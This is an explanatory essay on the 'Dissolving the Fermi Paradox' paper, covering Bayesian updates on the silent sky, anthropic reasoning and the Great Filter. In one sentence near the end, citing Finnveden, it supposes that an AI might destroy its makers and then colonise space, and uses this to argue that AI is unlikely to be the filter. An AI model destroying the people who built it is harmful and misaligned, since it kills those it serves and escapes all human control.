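Some readers accept the calculation but object to the paper's title. If N is tiny, at least one factor in the Drake equation must be tiny, and the paper doesn't establish which one or why. They say Fermi's question is still open and a real solution would identify the difficult step. In one critic's parody of the argument, Drake and Sagan expected many civilizations, Tipler and the physicist John Barrow expected far fewer than one per galaxy, so anyone too lazy to settle the debate can give each side a 50% chance and declare the paradox dissolved.

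The parody describes the model fairly accurately, since life is common in about half the draws and rare in the other half. But it leaves out the reasons for taking the rare half seriously, which are the paper's main contribution. The exact split also matters less than the parody implies. If the chance of an empty galaxy were 10% instead of 50%, finding one would be mildly surprising, but not a paradox.

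Others doubt that anyone was ever confused. In their view, people who multiplied their best guesses and got millions of civilizations looked for the factor they had overestimated, rather than deciding that science had broken down. That is true of many writers, but some kept the large N and looked for reasons why all those civilizations might be hidden or dead. The paper removes the need for such theories.

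The best defence of the title is that a question can be open without being a paradox. Nobody knows how human language evolved, but nobody calls that a paradox, because it doesn't contradict anything people had good reason to expect. In the paper's toy example, single best guesses make an empty galaxy as unlikely as tossing 144 heads in a row. Replacing those guesses with ranges makes it only slightly less likely than tossing two heads in a row, which needs no special explanation.

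Sandberg, Drexler and Ord claim to have removed this contradiction, but they don't claim to have found the factor responsible for the silence. The silence alone may not be enough to identify that factor. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) searches a model with eight parameters for every combination that makes the chance of contact 5% or less. These combinations tend to have short-lived civilizations and frequent catastrophes that wipe out all life on a planet. The other parameters can lie almost anywhere in their ranges, and the combinations don't fall into distinct groups that would point to one explanation.

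## What do the silent sky and our own existence add, and do they threaten our future?

To take the silence of the sky into account, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord revise their prior with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence:

Pr(N | silence) = Pr(silence | N) × Pr(N) / Pr(silence)

A value of N becomes more credible if it made the silence likely, and less credible if it made the silence surprising. The difficult term is Pr(silence | N), because it depends on what astronomers should have noticed by now. The paper tries four versions of it:

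| What nobody has found | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| (before looking) | 52% | 38% |
| A civilization among 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| A civilization within 18 parsecs | 57% | 42% |
| A civilization using the energy of a whole galaxy | 66% | 54% |
| Any settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

### Why radio silence is weak evidence

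Suppose N civilizations live among the galaxy's 300 billion stars. The chance that a sample of 1,000 stars includes none of them is (1 − N/300 billion)^1,000. This is still 99.7% when N is a million, so finding no civilizations in such a sample rules out only an extremely crowded galaxy.

The second version assumes that nobody lives within 18 parsecs (59 light-years), roughly the distance at which humanity's ordinary radio emissions might be detectable. The chance of this is e^(−4πNd³/3V), where d is the distance and V is the volume of the galaxy. The paper instead prints 1 minus this expression, the chance that somebody does live that close. This seems to be only a misprint, since the reported result, 57%, moves in the right direction, but that figure looks too high. Only about 3,400 stars lie within 18 parsecs, so this evidence should be only slightly stronger than a sample of 1,000, and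 a hand calculation again gives 53%. The difference may come from the volume the paper assumed for the galaxy.

Radio contact also depends on timing. Crawford points out that sender and receiver have to exist at about the same time, allowing for the signal's travel time, which is unlikely unless civilizations are very common or very long-lived. Philipp Spahn and Elmar Teufl model this problem in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*. In their model, planets move at random between four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life, and a "Space Age" in which a civilization sends and receives signals. Contact occurs if signals from a Space Age civilization within 500 light-years reach Earth during the 65 years in which humanity has been listening.

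Spahn and Teufl tried 100,000 random combinations of parameters. The median chance of contact was below 7% if a tenth of stars have a habitable planet, and below 42% if six tenths do. When they kept only the combinations in which a Space Age takes about 4.5 billion years to appear, as it did on Earth, the median was at most 5.4%, even if six tenths of stars have a habitable planet. Life is never astronomically rare in this model, so a lack of contact can be unsurprising even in a galaxy where many planets have life.

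However, the result is sensitive to its assumptions. The model assumes that a Space Age lasts at most 10,000 years on average and that extinctions are fairly common. In the example Spahn and Teufl base on Earth's history, the chance of contact is 23%. Lowering two of the three extinction rates from 10% to 1% raises their upper bound on that chance to 100%. A paradox also remains if planets typically reach a Space Age in less than a billion years. Because nobody travels in this model, it can't explain why aliens haven't settled Earth.

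### Why an unsettled Earth is strong evidence

Most published estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around 10 million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age, so an unsettled Earth is evidence against past civilizations as well as living ones. Sandberg adds in his FAQ that a civilization spread over many stars would be hard to eliminate, because it would survive even if parts collapsed.

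Suppose Earth stays unsettled only if no other civilization has arisen in the galaxy in ten billion years. Under the paper's distributions, the fact that Earth is unsettled then makes it practically certain that N is below 1, and about 90% likely that we are alone in the observable universe. If only one civilization in a hundred ever spreads, these probabilities are still above 99% and about 87%.

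These results are close to the paper's 99.6% and 85%, but the settlement formula printed in the paper can't produce them. In that formula, the chance of silence never falls below two thirds, however many civilizations there have been, so the evidence could raise the 52% to 62% at most. Chrisman and colleagues at Lumina tried and failed to reproduce the settlement result. The paper's figures probably come from a different version, since its supplement describes several.

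The evidence on energy use comes from a survey of 100,000 galaxies, which found none where a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord assume a 50% chance that using this much is possible and, if it is, a 1% chance that any given civilization does it. Chrisman and colleagues noticed that the printed formula for the chance of silence omits N. If that chance were the same for every N, silence couldn't change anyone's beliefs about N. The omission must therefore be another misprint, and the supplement has a version that includes N. Putting N back gives about 67% and 54%, in line with the paper.

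This reasoning could fail if there is a systematic reason why we would see nothing, for example if interstellar travel is impossible or every civilization hides. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" allows for this and concludes that its results hold unless one considers such a failure very likely. That is roughly right for small doubts. A 10% chance that the settlement evidence is worthless lowers the 99.6% to about 90%. But a 50% chance lowers it to about 67%, closer to the original 52% than one might expect, because the silence is evidence for any theory on which we would see nothing anyway.

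### Does our existence show that life is common?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that our own existence is no evidence of how common life is. Whether life starts easily or hardly ever, anyone who asks how common it is must live on a planet where it started. Observing that life started on our planet therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and can't favour either. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord follow Carter and draw no conclusion from our existence.

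Baak and Snoek disagree, building on work by Daniel Whitmire. If a coin has landed heads ten times in a row, we should judge whether it is fair by asking how likely ten heads were before the tosses, even though the result is now certain. Baak and Snoek argue that we should likewise ask how likely a civilization was before life began on Earth. If n is the expected number of civilizations in the observable universe, including ours, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). They reject values of n below 0.051 because the chance would then be less than 5%.

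In their version of the model, this lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls only from 48% to 32%. This is because one civilization per observable universe is enough to meet the limit, and the observable universe has tens of billions of times as many stars as the Milky Way.

The weak point in Baak and Snoek's argument is the choice of the observable universe. They say that the limit should not be based on the Milky Way alone, because life also had chances to arise around all the other stars. But the same is true of stars beyond the edge of the observable universe, which is only the distance from which light has had time to reach us. If space is large enough, someone will exist somewhere even if life is extraordinarily rare, and will always be at the centre of their own observable universe. In the coin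 example, ten heads in a row are no surprise if a million people were tossing coins and we hear only from those who got ten heads.

The lower limit therefore depends on the size of the whole universe. If the whole universe has 10^20 times as many stars as the observable part, the limit drops by twenty orders of magnitude. With the paper's full range for f_l, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would be about 20%. If the universe is infinite, the limit disappears and the chance returns to 38%. Baak and Snoek acknowledge that philosophers and statisticians dispute whether their coin argument applies to our own existence.

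Brewer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a more general theory. They find that our existence supports only hypotheses on which at least one observer was likely to arise somewhere. If the universe has K suitable sites, the chance of observers arising at each one is probably not much smaller than 1/K. Since nobody knows K, life could be very rare.

### Counting observers

The self-indication assumption is more radical. It treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. If one hypothesis implies a thousand times as many such observers as another, its odds relative to the other rise a thousandfold. Applying this rule to the paper's prior practically eliminates the cases where life is extremely rare. But it raises the average number of civilizations per planet only about sevenfold, because that average already came almost entirely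 from the cases where life is common.

Lukas Finnveden combined this rule with the paper's distributions in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). The calculation considers civilizations that could travel between galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. About 1.7 × 10^16 Earth-like planets were close enough, and formed early enough, for such a civilization to have reached us already. The silence therefore makes it very unlikely that more than about one planet in 10^15 produces one, while the self-indication assumption reduces the weight of much lower values. Together, these leave a narrow range around one planet in 2.6 × 10^16.

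The vast uncertainty about the origin of life hardly affects this result. When Finnveden lowered the median rate of abiogenesis from one event per planet to one per 10^100 planets, the result changed by only about 3%. We would still almost certainly be alone in the Milky Way, but not in the universe. On average, colonists from Earth would find 95% of the space they could reach already occupied.

The self-indication assumption infers too much from too little evidence. Brewer and colleagues describe a prisoner who has spent a lifetime alone in a cell. If the prisoner's initial belief is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, this kind of reasoning could make them 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, even though they have never seen the sky. Philosophers call this the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. Brewer and colleagues avoid it by also taking into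 account the chance of being this particular observer among all who exist. That chance shrinks as the number of observers grows, which cancels the extra weight the assumption gives to universes with many observers.

There is no consensus on which rule is right. Ord used the self-indication assumption in a 2022 paper with Jay Olson, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, but he may have been exploring its implications rather than endorsing it. The disagreement concerns the observable universe much more than the galaxy, where the fact that aliens haven't settled Earth is the stronger evidence.

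### Is the Great Filter behind us?

The silence worries some people because of an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. Many steps lead from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. Nobody seems to have completed them all, so at least one must be extremely hard. Hanson called the hard step or steps the Great Filter. We have already been lucky if the filter is in our past, for example at the origin of life, but if it is in our future, civilizations like ours almost never get much further. The easier the past steps turn out to be, the worse our prospects look, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes we find no alien life.

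Sandberg, Drexler and Ord answer that the silence mainly lowers our estimate of whichever factor we know least about. Suppose the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. If N turns out to be lower than expected, each factor takes a share of the reduction proportional to the square of its standard deviation:

share of factor i = σ_i² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + …)

The standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude for the expected number of times life starts on a planet, but only 2.3 for L, the lifetime of a civilization. Each factor's share of a shortfall in N is proportional to its variance, the square of the standard deviation, which is 2,500 for the first and about 5 for L. If N were 100 orders of magnitude lower than expected, L would account for only about 0.2 of those orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.6.

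The full simulation shows the same pattern. The median of f_l drops from 0.64 to 0.09 (a factor of 7) after the survey of 1,000 stars, and to 3 × 10^(−38) (a factor of about 10^37) after the settlement evidence. The median of L never falls by much more than a factor of 2.

The settlement evidence, though, leaves L unchanged merely because it depends on how many civilizations have arisen, which is N divided by L, so the lifetime cancels out. The model does not account for the possibility that civilizations usually die before they can spread, which is what a future filter would mean.

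Using the paper's figures, if every civilization spreads, the chance of an unsettled Earth is about 38/85, or 45%, because Earth is unsettled in every draw where the observable universe is empty. If no civilization ever spreads, the chance is 100%. The silence therefore raises the odds of the second hypothesis against the first by a factor of about 2.2. Someone who gave the second hypothesis a 10% chance beforehand should now give it about 20%. The silence would be overwhelming evidence for that hypothesis to anyone who was sure that civilizations arise often.

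### When the reassurance fails

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* states two conditions under which its conclusion would change. One is that the uncertainty about past steps shrinks to less than seven orders of magnitude, which is roughly the uncertainty about L. The other is that f_c, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, also turns out to be radically uncertain.

The first condition is closer to being met than it sounds. If one accepts Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 for fast abiogenesis and keeps the paper's other ranges, the chance of an unsettled Earth when everyone spreads falls from 45% to about 6%. The silence then multiplies the odds that nobody ever spreads by about 16, raising the probability from 10% to more than 60%. Uncertainty about later steps, such as the evolution of intelligence, prevents this, but the main model keeps that uncertainty artificially narrow.

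A discovery of life elsewhere would have a similar effect. Chrisman and colleagues considered Saturn's moon Titan, where the chemistry near the surface has unexplained features that two scientists had predicted as possible signs of life. Any organisms there would live in liquid methane at about −190 °C, so they would presumably have originated separately from life on Earth. If someone confirmed such microbes, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy would fall from 48.5% to 6.6%, before taking the silence into account. The drop is large because one further example would nearly rule out the half of the model in which life almost never starts. With their milder distribution for f_l, the chance would fall only from 23% to 13.6%.

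But if life is common, we would still have to explain why no other civilization has settled Earth. Even the lowest values in the paper's other ranges imply one new civilization in the galaxy every ten million years, or a thousand over the galaxy's history. Either intelligence would have to be much rarer than those ranges allow, or something would have to stop civilizations from spreading.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" treats the factors as independent, but correlations between them could also change the result. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that strong correlations can change what the silence implies about the Great Filter in unexpected ways. For example, if the conditions that make intelligence evolve easily also make it self-destructive, evidence that intelligence is rare would be good news about our survival. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord tested two possible sources of correlation,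 life spreading between planets and bursts of radiation that sterilise whole regions, and found only modest effects.

Katja Grace's objection is more fundamental, because it replaces the paper's treatment of our existence with the self-indication assumption. Suppose two galaxies each have a million habitable planets. In one, a single planet reaches our stage and its civilization survives. In the other, all million planets reach our stage and none gets any further. Both look silent to their inhabitants so far, but the second has a million times as many observers in our position, so the assumption favours it by a million to one. The filter is then almost certainly ahead of us. Alexey Turchin argues similarly in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* that we should expect to live in a universe where life spreads between stars, because such a universe would have far more civilizations.

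Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption has to take this argument seriously, even with a wide distribution for f_l. Finnveden accepts the logic but doubts that it should change what we do. If no civilization can ever leave its solar system, there may be vast numbers of civilizations in our position, but each can influence only a tiny part of the universe. If civilizations can spread, fewer are in our position, but each can influence far more. For someone who wants to do the most good in total, these effects roughly cancel, so the decision depends on how plausible each scenario was to begin with.

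### What follows for human survival

A filter ahead need not be a catastrophe, since civilizations might survive for billions of years without travelling between stars, either because it is impossible or because they don't want to. The factor of 2.2 covers all these possibilities, so the evidence for extinction alone is weaker. Artificial intelligence is an especially poor candidate for the filter. As Finnveden notes, an AI that destroyed its makers would probably colonise space itself, and we would then expect to see AIs instead of their makers.

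None of this makes humanity safe. Sandberg warns in his FAQ that "a past great filter does not imply our safety". If life is so rare that no one else has reached our stage, the sky holds no evidence of how civilizations like ours end. Estimates of the danger from nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI have to come from studying those dangers directly, and the sky's silence is no reason to lower them.
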